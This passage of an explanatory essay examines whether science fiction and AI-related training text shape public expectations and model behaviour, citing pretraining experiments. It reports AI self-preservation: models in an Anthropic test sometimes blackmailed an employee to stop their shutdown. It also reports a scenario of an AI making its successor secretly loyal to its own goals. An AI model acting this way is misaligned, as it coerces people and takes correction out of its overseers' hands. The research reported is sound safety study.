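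This summer's break-ins cannot explain worries that people already had in 2025, but they may have added to them. They most likely did so through news coverage, since following the news predicted changes of opinion in 2020 and watching science fiction did not. Favourable coverage went with growing support then, and coverage of agents attacking a real company might well reduce support. To show that it had, pollsters would need to have asked the public the same question before and after July, and to separate the effect of the attacks from everything else that happened this year.

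### Machines that can say why

Fictional machines usually talk, and most can give their reasons. HAL tells Bowman why it will not let him back into the ship, and Colossus explains its plan on television. In "The Evitable Conflict", a Machine refuses to explain an error, but apparently could if it chose. Writers need machines that can explain themselves so that the audience can follow the plot. Someone who grew up on such stories might assume that every AI system has reasons it could state, and that a company that gives none must be hiding them.

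The surveys do not test this idea. Nader and colleagues asked Americans about ten things AI might be able to do, including solving problems, interpreting speech and feeling emotions, but explaining its own decisions was not one of them. A simpler explanation for why people expect reasons is that they are used to getting them from loan officers, teachers and judges. They would probably want them from a bank's software even if there were no films about robots.

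If fiction does have this effect, it could make people too ready to believe chatbots. Like HAL, a chatbot can give reasons in good English, but they may not be the real ones. Researchers could test this by showing some people a film in which a computer explains itself and others a film in which it doesn't, then comparing how much the two groups believe a chatbot's false explanation of its own answer.

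### When the audience is a machine

Some of the text that language models learn from is about AI that deceives people or refuses to be switched off. A model trained on many such accounts might learn that AIs behave this way and then do the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy and suggests filtering gloomy predictions about AI out of the training data.

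In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models by giving them the role of an assistant with access to a company's emails. In one version, the assistant learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude and models from other companies sometimes tried to blackmail him, threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. In May 2026 Anthropic said it thought the models had learned this behavior from online writing that portrays AI as evil and wanting to preserve itself (Euronews, 2026).

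The company's technical account is more careful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) first explains that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with little about acting as an agent. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar situation Claude took the emails for the start of a dramatic story and continued it as the text it had learned from would suggest. They write that its expectations of how such a story goes most likely came from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though it were playing somebody else, which supports part of this account.

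The researchers then trained models on new AI-written stories about machines that behave well. The stories did not mention blackmail. Training on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The effect of this kind of training lasted through later stages.

This shows that stories in the training data can improve a model's behaviour, but not that other stories caused the bad behaviour. Aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Training without stories also worked. After training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, bad behaviour in three related tests fell from 22% to about 1%. On 3 October Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail.

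A better test of the cause would be to train otherwise similar models on different text from the beginning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four fairly small language models. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with text about evil machines such as HAL. The third got the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents describing AI systems that behave badly, and the fourth got the same mix but with documents describing AI systems that behave well.

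The researchers then put the models in thousands of imaginary situations and had them choose between two actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, first on questions that matched the topics of the added documents and then on questions that did not.

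| Training text | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on affects its answers. But the extra accounts of bad behaviour did little harm, and none on the other questions. After the kind of further training companies use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained on these accounts chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The benefit of the good examples also lasted through the further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared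 with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The experiment cannot show how much of this is due to fiction, because the artificial documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots. The filter also removed factual discussion of AI along with stories. Safety researchers have written some of the most detailed accounts of machines that deceive their makers, so if such text does influence models, the work of Omohundro and Bostrom may have contributed as much as James Cameron's films.

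The models were also far smaller than today's best, and they only picked an answer instead of acting over several hours with real tools. Choosing the bad option in a quiz is quite different from breaking into a company. The motive for the attack on Hugging Face can also be explained without fiction.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be useful for some factual writing, such as detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching.
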